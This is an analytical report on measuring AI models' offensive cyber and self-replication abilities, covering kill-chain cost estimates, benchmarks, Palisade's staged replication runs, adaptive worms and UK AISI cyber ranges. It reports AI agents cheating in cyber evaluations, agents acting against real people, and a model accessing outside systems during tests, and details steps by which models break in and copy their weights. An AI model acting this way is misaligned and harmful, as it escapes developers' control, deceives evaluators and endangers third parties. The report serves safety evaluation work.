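Finally, the basket consists of attacks that people have already carried out. A fixed basket of goods can distort inflation figures because it misses shoppers switching to whatever has become cheaper, and a fixed basket of attacks can miss attackers switching methods in the same way. For example, researching ten thousand small companies to write a convincing email to each one's bookkeeper would have taken too much human labour, so such a campaign would hardly appear in past records. It might be among the first that a capable model makes worthwhile. The 12,000 recorded attempts do involve AI, but only the models available at the time. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the basket, which will help once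 new kinds of attack have appeared in the data.

### What defenders gained

Like the original kill chain, the framework is more convincing as a guide for defenders than as a forecast. Rodriguez and colleagues compared existing AI evaluations with the attack chain and found that testers had concentrated on exploiting flaws and paid much less attention to evasion (hiding from security software) and persistence (keeping access to a machine over time). Gemini 2.0 Flash had its highest success rate in this neglected area. This gives defenders a reason to work on detecting intruders after a break-in, for example those who switch off security tools, misuse legitimate programs or disguise their traffic.

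The cost estimates complicate this advice. Rodriguez and colleagues associate these skills mainly with installation and with command and control, which together made up less than 10% of the cost of the thirteen attacks, so help with those stages would hardly matter on the cost-collapse argument alone. Defenders still have reason to take evasion seriously, because hiding well also makes an attack more likely to succeed and lets the intruder stay longer, and neither benefit shows up as a lower cost.

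Companies can also use the framework in practice attacks. Security teams often test their defences by imitating a known attack group, and Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding the AI help that group could plausibly get. Their example is APT42, an Iranian state-backed group that uses elaborate deception to get into the networks of NGOs, journalists and academics. The researchers propose judging a defence by how much it raises attackers' costs again after AI has lowered them.

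The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that AI developers write detailed threat scenarios that name the kill-chain stages involved, and that they look for bottlenecks where AI could meaningfully help attackers.

### Coverage instead of cost

The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB) was instead designed to cover the whole range of attackers' behaviour. Its 15 new challenges include at least one technique from each of the 14 tactics then in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 75% and 73%. The benchmark's designers concluded that frontier models already posed a high risk.

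That conclusion is nearly the opposite of DeepMind's, and the two teams reached their conclusions within about a year of each other. They tested different models on different tasks, so a 75% success rate on one set of tasks cannot be compared with 22% on the other. 3CB covers every ATT&CK tactic, but a single task has to stand for a whole tactic, and its 15 challenges leave nearly all of ATT&CK's more than 600 techniques and variants untested. It also leaves out the manipulation of people, which phishing depends on. Its designers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real attacks.

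3CB found a weakness that a search for the stages requiring the most effort would probably miss. In one challenge, the model had to find a plain-text password in a long list of past commands. The designers expected this to be very easy, but only GPT-4o managed it, with a completion rate of 3%, possibly because the other commands were a distraction. A person could do the task in moments, so it would not look like a bottleneck, yet it could stop a model working alone. The failure hardly matters when a person is using the model, because they can read the list themselves. DeepMind's selection of tasks is therefore suited to measuring how much a model helps a human attacker, while 3CB's broader coverage is better for finding what might stop an autonomous one.

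### Google's thresholds and later results

Google makes its release decisions under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks from AI. The policy defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For cyber, a model reaches the first level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" to give warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, was the first model to cross the cyber alert threshold.

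For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Google still used the 50 challenges but concentrated on the 12 hard ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 1 of these, Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The rise reflects better elicitation as well as better models. A new harness prompted the model to plan and revise its plans, and let it run Python scripts and search the web. Google also allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

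Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the eleven challenges through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts read the records of those runs and judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them the intended way. They counted both as solved, which is the cautious choice when testing for dangerous capabilities.

Google had expected models to outgrow these challenges, so it commissioned a harder set that simulates entire attacks. One challenge might require reconnaissance, a first exploit, a search of the network and then a second exploit. The new set also covers all seven attack types in the basket. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish, which shows that a model can pass nearly every test of separate skills and still fail when it has to combine them. Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that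 the model was below the critical level, although it had crossed the alert threshold.

Whether that failure is decisive depends on who carries out the attack. Google's critical level concerns help to attackers, and the cost-collapse argument holds that making one expensive stage cheap can be dangerous even if people do everything else. A model that solves 11 of 12 hard challenges might already save a skilled group a lot of work. The 13 failures show that it could not complete such attacks alone with that harness, but they reveal little about how much work it would save a person who took over between stages. Google had security experts review all the results before deciding, and it kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

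Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro had, again above the alert threshold but below the critical level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published the same month, explains why clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk are hard to set. People keep finding new flaws and patching old ones, and an ability that counts as advanced today may become part of routine defence. Attackers and defenders also use the same skills, so a higher score does not by itself show that the balance has shifted towards attackers.

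By the autumn Google was managing the risk partly by controlling who could use its models first. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that Google initially gave the model to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's cyber abilities against the critical level and has separate sections on the safeguards, including how well they withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round them).

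Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October and also went to vetted defenders first. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work on software vulnerabilities. The experts DeepMind surveyed for its 2025 framework had estimated that about 46% of the cost of a major attack comes from weaponisation and exploitation, the stages that depend most on such work.

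## Self-replication tested in parts and then as a whole

Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google's simulated attacks, but that total doesn't show where the attempts failed. Research on self-replication is more detailed. Researchers first tested its parts separately and then, in 2026, counted how many full runs reached each stage. A model replicates itself if it gets hold of another computer and sets up a working copy of itself there without human help. The copy can then try to do the same.

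### Replication in four parts

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. Once copies run elsewhere, someone has to disable each one, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described this danger in its 2024 rogue replication threat model, which treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

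RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides replication into four parts:

- obtaining resources, such as computing power
- getting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without which nobody can run it
- deploying the weights on new machines
- persisting there, so that the copy keeps running

These parts need different skills, and different organizations can block each one. For instance, a cloud company can check its customers' identities, while the developer protects the model's weights. An evaluator can also test each part without letting a model spread.

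Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it is much more lenient than an ordinary success rate. If the attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% requires only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt. An agent that scores exactly 50% pass@10 on each of four stages would complete all four about 6% of the time with ten tries per stage, but only about once in 50,000 runs with one try per stage. RepliBench never joined the parts into a single run, so its scores can't show which figure is closer to an agent's real success rate.

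*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also scored each task independently. Eight models each attempted five tasks, from copying their own code within a folder to placing a copy in a neighbouring container, an isolated environment that works much like a separate computer. They passed in 26 of the 40 cases. The tests left out obtaining computing power, which the researchers considered central to more advanced replication but too complex to simulate.

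Their combined score also ranked the models oddly. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and came last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first. The score is a geometric mean, so one value near zero lowers it sharply. That would suit a chain in which one failure stops everything, but the score for each task also rewarded speed and low resource use. Gemini's low values came from tasks it had completed, apparently too slowly and with too many resources.

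Tests of parts and tests of longer sequences can seem to contradict each other. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed two 2025 studies of self-replication. They counted RepliBench as evidence against the ability, because models fell short on its subtasks. They counted as evidence for it an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), replicated itself in 70% of runs. Given this conflict, Uuk and colleagues rated autonomous replication "speculative", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication.

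The two results may be compatible. Pan and colleagues tested several parts of self-replication together, but they gave their agent direct access to the target machine, so it never had to obtain one, which is an obstacle that RepliBench covers.

### Palisade's full runs

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade made the agent break into the target machine first. They did more than 1,000 runs and published the results in May 2026. In most runs, the agent started in one container on a server and had to attack another, which hosted a web application. The researchers built four of these applications, each with a different deliberate flaw. They named the target and told the agent what to achieve, but it had to find the flaw itself.

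The evaluation had eight milestones. The break-in involved finding the application, getting login details, logging in to the machine and gaining full control of it. The copying involved finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered.

The open-weight models copied themselves. Because the Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers, they could not copy themselves and instead installed a copy of the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

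Many runs ended in a refusal, including 46 of GPT-5.4's 82. Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates, which is reasonable for a measure of ability. Counting them as failures would lower GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%.

Every run began at the first milestone, so the researchers could measure the conditional rates that the chain rule requires. The table shows how many runs reached each milestone for three Claude models, all tested on the same application with the same harness.

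| Milestone | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Found the application | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Got login details | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Logged in | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Gained full control | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Found the model's files | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Transferred the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the software | 4 | 26 | 34 |
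| Got an answer from the copy | 2 | 6 | 29 |
| Full runs completed | 6% | 16% | 81% |

### The weak link moves

Claude Opus 4 completed every stage of the break-in in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Its main difficulty was transferring the weights, which it managed in 8 of the 35 runs in which it found them. An evaluator who tested only the break-in would have scored Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 at 100% and Opus 4.6 at 97%, ranking Opus 4.6 last even though it was the best of the three at replicating.

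Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, nearly four times Opus 4's rate. However, its success rate for full runs was less than three times Opus 4's, because the main bottleneck had moved to the last stage, where only 6 of the 26 copies it started gave an answer.

This would have been hard to predict from Opus 4's results, because only four of its runs had reached the last stage. Two of those four passed it, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 93% for the true success rate.

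Removing the weight-transfer bottleneck would not have been enough either. If a person had transferred the weights for Opus 4 every time, and its success rates on the later steps had stayed the same, about 24% of its runs would have produced a working copy.

Opus 4.6 got an answer from 29 of the 34 copies it started. The last stage was still its weakest, but only 15% of the runs that reached it now failed there. Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4. Anyone who relied on the difficulty of transferring weights would have lost that reassurance after six months, and anyone who then relied on the last stage would have lost it three months later.

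The GPT models improved less evenly. Among runs that reached the stage of starting the software, GPT-5 succeeded in none of 20, GPT-5.1 in 1 of 22 and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 29. GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 at transferring the weights, succeeding in 28% of the runs that had found them, compared with 48% for GPT-5. A newer model can therefore be worse at an individual stage even when the longer trend is upwards.

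Results from the open-weight models show the effect of handoffs between agents. To avoid overloading a single agent's working memory, the researchers had the first agent break in and then launch a second to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control in 30 of 47 runs but launched the second agent in only 15, and 9 of those 15 produced a working copy.

Success at breaking in again predicted completion of the full run poorly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained full control in 81% of its runs but completed only 13% of full runs. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in 58% of its runs and completed 33% of full runs, the same share as GPT-5.4.

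### A success rate of 119%

The milestone table for the second application contains an impossible success rate of 119% for gaining full control. In 114 runs, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B got the login details 108 times, logged in 90 times and gained full control 107 times. Air and colleagues calculate each stage's rate by dividing the number of runs that reached it by the number that reached the previous stage, which for full control is 107 divided by 90.

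The second application's flaw let the agent run commands on the machine directly, so it could gain full control without logging in. At least 17 runs must have done so. The researchers had kept the list of milestones from the first application, where logging in was part of the expected route.

Multiplying the rates in the table gives the correct share of runs with full control, 94%, because the 90 cancels out. But 119% cannot be a conditional rate, because the 107 runs with full control include some that never logged in.

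An evaluator who assumed that logging in was necessary would have put the chance of gaining full control at no more than 79%, the share of runs that logged in. The difference is modest here, and the researchers could see it because they let runs continue after failing to log in. If they had ended those runs, all their rates would have stayed below 100%, and they would have recorded at least 17 successful break-ins as failures.

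GPT-5.1 has a rate of 101% for a different reason. It gained full control of the target in 77 runs but found the model's files in 78. Those files were on the machine where the agent started, so it could find them without first breaking into the target.

In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from its starting machine, but in some it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. The researchers had not suggested this, and they saw it most often with Opus 4.6. An open-weight model could copy itself this way without stealing its weights, so a low score on stealing weights would be little reassurance that it can't self-replicate. Opus 4.6 could not have copied itself this way, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

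### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could go on to replicate itself. They saved a target machine exactly as a successful agent had left it, then used the copy there to attack the next application. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had completed 19% of runs against the first application. Its copies completed 9% against the second and 6% at the third step, which used two different applications. The copies still broke in and gained full control in at least 94% of runs at both later steps. Most failures again came when the copies had to launch the second agent or copy the model.

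At these rates, about one chain in a thousand would produce three successive copies if each step were attempted once. The researchers nevertheless completed such a chain with Qwen3.6-27B, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the model one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same on the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same on the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. The last copy was fully working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

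Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its runs against the first application. If it did equally well at every step, and the steps were independent, it would complete three steps in a row about 4% of the time. The completed chain proves that replication of this kind is possible, but a single success is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

Success in a single attempt matters less if the copies can keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 seven-day runs of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm identified a machine's flaw in 82% of attempts and gained administrator access in 44%. It then installed a working copy of itself on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

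Those figures imply that at most 39% of attempts produced a new copy (0.44 × 0.88). The worm still spread to an average of 61.8% of the network because its copies kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed. Measured per machine rather than per attempt, its eventual success rates were 95% for identifying the flaw and, where it did, 74% for taking control of the machine.

The network made such persistence easy, because every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and nobody was defending them. The test also left out part of replication, since the researchers supplied a shared pool of GPUs, the processors that run large models, for the copies to use. In a separate test, the worm had to set up its own language model on a new machine with a GPU, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

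### What the full runs left out

Palisade's test was end-to-end only in that one run went from a named target to a working copy. Each application had a single, fairly easy flaw and exposed the machine's login details, which real applications rarely do. The test environment had no firewalls or intrusion detection. The test ended when the copy answered, so it did not measure whether a copy could survive attempts to remove it.

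The agent also didn't have to find a suitable machine. To host Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a machine needs powerful GPUs and room for about 119 gigabytes of weights, and few servers on the internet have such GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable and exploitable machines is probably the main remaining bottleneck outside the laboratory. If Opus 4.6 found one in only 1% of attempts, its success rate would fall from 81% to less than 1%.

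The Claude and GPT results also measure something easier than self-replication. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to obtain its own weights from Anthropic's systems, then find hardware able to run them. The 81% is better evidence of how well it could spread an open-weight model.

On the other hand, the researchers did not adapt the harness to particular models or train any model for the task, and either step might have raised the success rates.

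People disagree about how much defenders would change the results. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said that moving so much data across a monitored network would probably attract attention. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, described the system as "more a worm with a planner attached". The experts were more concerned about criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks than about models escaping on their own.

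Air and colleagues respond that a copy might go unnoticed because companies that run AI models routinely transfer large files and start new GPU servers. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The experts' objection is therefore strongest for ordinary office networks, but few of those have machines that could host the copy. Only a test with active defenders could show how often they would notice a copy in a data centre.

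### Replication in company safety frameworks

As these abilities improved, Anthropic and OpenAI gave replication less weight in the policies that govern their releases. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication one of the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement the required safeguards in time.

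Air and colleagues recount that in October 2024 Anthropic turned replication into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. In February 2026 Anthropic removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last covers some of the same worries about autonomous AI, but it is about sabotage by systems that people rely on and trust with sensitive assets, so a model could meet it without being able to copy itself.

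OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked replication as a risk and allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower in every tracked category. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to its new research categories, which cover areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and tests for these areas, but replication no longer determined whether it could release a model.

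The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a developer cannot rely on defending only against moves it can describe in detail, especially when it comes to autonomous replication. Palisade's results give this some support, because Opus 4.6 sometimes downloaded weights without anyone suggesting it, and a list of expected stages might not include that step. But the objection leaves open what a developer should measure in place of known stages, and how high a score should stop a release.

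OpenAI may revise this policy again. In August 2026, the company was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Parts of the replication chain can still trigger safeguards under other risk categories. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This threshold covers the break-in half of Palisade's experiment, which may well be the hardest part on well-defended machines.

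On Palisade's easy targets, however, the Claude models broke in almost every time, and the whole rise from 6% to 81% came from getting better at transferring files, starting software and getting the copy to answer. Those are ordinary system administration skills, and a developer that watched only for better hacking could easily overlook improvement in them.

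## Simulated networks with a planned attack route

Palisade gave its agents a named machine with one deliberate flaw, but an intruder in a company network usually has to cross many machines, often using something found on one to get into another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated networks called cyber ranges to find out whether models can do this. It has also tested many of the same models on separate hacking tasks, so its results show how well scores on those tasks predict success at a full attack.

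### Why AISI added ranges to its CTF tasks

CTFs suited AISI because a program can score them quickly, and AISI often has little time to test a new model before release. By February 2025, it was putting most of its new work into cyber ranges instead. Ghanem (2025) gave the institute's reasons in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

A CTF has an all-or-nothing result, so a model that nearly solves the puzzle scores the same as one that gets nowhere. Evaluators can measure partial progress by reading the records of each run or adding preset checkpoints, but the puzzles also leave out much of a real attack. Most consist of a few Linux containers that are all visible to one another, and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. They contain few false leads and rarely include monitoring that might catch the intruder. Puzzle designers also avoid the patient searching that would bore human players. Ghanem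 thought this dull work probably includes the bottlenecks evaluators most need to measure.

AISI's ranges consist of virtual machines running different operating systems, with firewalls between parts of the network. The parts also have to fit together. In Ghanem's example, a PDF in one part of the network reveals how another part works. Software that assembles ranges from ready-made flaws has trouble producing links like this, so people have to plan the attack by hand. According to *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the security company SpecterOps, AISI credits the company with designing and building its ranges.

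### Thirty-two steps to take over a company

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and ends in an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. AISI counts the steps the agent completes in each run and averages the count over several runs, usually ten.

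The agent starts with access to the network. Ghanem explained that attackers can get this access in many ways, and that AISI was more interested in what a model does with it. The range therefore skips most of Lockheed Martin's chain and splits up the chain's last stage, which Engel thought contained most of the work.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each had a fixed budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8.

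Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. An operator can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill. A run with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what the same model could do with the same harness. AISI and the security company Irregular found the same problem in other tests, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* advises evaluators to use large budgets for recent models.

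No model had completed The Last Ones when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

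Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between 3 and 6 about a quarter of the time.

### What an average of 22 steps hides

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across ten runs in April. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Ten runs that all stopped at step 22 would have the same average, as would six complete takeovers and four runs that stopped at step 7. The average therefore doesn't show how likely the model is to finish or where a typical run stops.

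The table shows the same calculation for other models, all with 100 million tokens. The figures for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from a joint assessment that AISI published in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Average steps | Complete runs | Average steps in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
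| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 complete nearly the same number of steps on average, but only Kimi K3 took over the network. One success is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is the better attacker, but it shows that a model can average about half the steps and still sometimes complete the attack. If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one takeover.

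Step counts also give every step equal weight. In the first set of tests, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated at the time that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole range, so the run completed only 43% of the work. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

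Weighting each step by expert time would only partly correct for this, because a step that is slow for a person may be easy for a model. The hidden password in 3CB, by contrast, was easy for a person but hard for nearly every model.

Steps are also hard to count when an agent leaves the route the designers planned. An agent that jumps from step 11 to step 20 has made more progress than one that stops at step 12, but evaluators have to decide how to score the steps it skipped. Palisade had this problem with agents that gained full control without logging in. Evaluators need to check the final result too, since in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a separate incident that month, agents with the internet access that AISI normally allowed in its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

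Despite these faults, step counts were more useful than completion rates until April 2026. Every model before Mythos Preview had a completion rate of zero, so completion rates would have shown no difference between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, even though the average number of steps completed rose nearly sixfold between them.

### Cooling Tower and the stages nobody reached

Cooling Tower looked much harder than The Last Ones. In the first set of tests, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps. None completed more than three, so none attempted steps five to seven.

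Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure was little evidence either way about its industrial skills. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model could take over an office network but couldn't attack industrial equipment.

In May the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Between three and ten of those runs reached the industrial part, so the success rate among runs that got that far was between 30% and 100%. The newer checkpoint may have been better than April's at industrial systems, or April's may already have had the industrial skills and the newer one may only have been better at getting past the office computers.

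An evaluator could have found this out in April by starting the model inside the control system with all the earlier steps already completed. That isolated score would have provided the information missing from the full run.

The distinction matters to the owner of a power station. If a model lacks industrial skills, the control system gives some protection even after an intruder reaches it. If the model only gets stuck in the office network, that protection disappears once someone else supplies access to the control system. AISI's result in April was compatible with either explanation.

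### Models that look alike on single tasks

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained problems such as exploiting a website or working out how a program works. AISI uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long an expert would take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

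In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

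The test was also nearly too easy for both models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit, so the longest tasks could no longer distinguish between the two models.

In May, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones six times and GPT-5.5 three times, but the two Mythos checkpoints differed by the same small amount, and both differences could be chance. The gap between each model's results on the long tasks and on the range is more informative. If the range were just two ten-hour tasks in a row, a model with near-perfect scores on tasks of that length should almost always finish, but Mythos Preview failed in 4 of 10 attempts. Either the range needs skills that the six long tasks don't cover, or the model performs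 worse when it has to join the steps together.

Results on easier tasks had also obscured differences between models. In April, Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level CTFs. UC Today described this as broadly comparable to other frontier models' results, but none of those models had completed The Last Ones.

The clearest comparison is between GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and Opus 4.6. They performed about equally well on 70 narrow tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, and progressed at about the same rate through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 then stalled, level with the older Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.6 reached an average of 16 steps. The lower token limit on the narrow tasks probably doesn't explain why GLM-5.2 kept up there but not in the later steps, because it still matched the same models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens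 and used its full set of 96 tasks.

AISI has few ranges and many narrow tasks, so it is cautious about the result. It also points out that a graph of completed steps doesn't show why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked a skill it needed at that point, or it may have struggled to sustain a long plan. Starting it at step 12 would help separate these explanations. If it then did as well as Opus 4.6, the obstacle was probably a particular step just before step 12. If it soon stalled again, even with a fresh start, it probably lacked skills that the later steps require.

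*AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides some independent evidence that length is itself a problem. On its open set of ranges, frontier models struggled with long sequences of actions after the first break-in. Their results also varied a lot from run to run, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from ten attempts.

### Irregular's three levels

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a set of private tests that the company builds from real incidents. Its staff work out what decisions the attackers faced, draw them as an attack tree, and then create a new network in which a model has to make similar decisions. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. Irregular distinguishes three levels of testing:

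- A task tests one skill, such as writing a piece of code.
- A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of the attack tree.
- A campaign is a full attack with several possible routes, in which the model has to choose between them and recover from its mistakes.

Irregular argues that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in order or to fix their own errors. It concludes that tests using only single tasks miss these failures and "therefore underestimate operational risk". But missing these failures makes a model look more capable than it is, so such tests overestimate the risk of the model completing an attack alone.

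In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 single-task challenges at least once. Its average success rate was 98% for attacks on simulated networks, 91% for finding and exploiting flaws, and 56% for avoiding detection. It solved only 7 of the 11 longer scenarios, with an average success rate of 28%. GPT-5.5 had almost identical scores on the single tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 did not.

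Even this gap doesn't prove that the model has trouble joining steps. Multiplying the three single-task rates gives 50%, so the model would succeed about 25% of the time in a scenario that needed two independent successes of each kind. That is close to the actual 28%, even though the calculation assumes no loss at the handoffs. However, Irregular reports that the model did worse when it had to keep a long line of reasoning consistent or make quick decisions.

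The 28% is also an average over very different scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved four of them, so if each scenario had the same number of attempts, its success rate on the other seven was about 44%. An attacker whose target resembles one of those seven has much better odds than 28%.

Irregular's conclusion is easier to defend if operational risk includes the help a model gives to people. The company is particularly concerned about attackers with little skill, who might need a model to plan the attack and tell them what to do next. A test of single tasks doesn't measure whether a model can do this. When Irregular tested GPT-5.5, it judged that the improvement over earlier models mattered most for novices and moderately skilled attackers. But a scenario that the model attempts alone doesn't measure how much it helps people either. That requires an uplift study with human participants.

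Single tasks can also underestimate risk by testing a skill that the attack doesn't need. AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 used 41 tasks from ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so the range evidently had a route that didn't need exploits that difficult. An evaluator who treated exploit writing as the bottleneck might have wrongly ruled out a network takeover.

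In Irregular's terms, The Last Ones falls between a path and a campaign. It covers the takeover of a whole network, but CAISI notes that it contains "an intentional attack path". The designers made sure at least one route works, which no attacker can count on in a real network. The range also has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Ghanem had said in 2025 that whether models could avoid getting caught was probably the first thing to check. Because of these limits, AISI restricted its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access. Its newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route.

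## Networks where nobody planned the route

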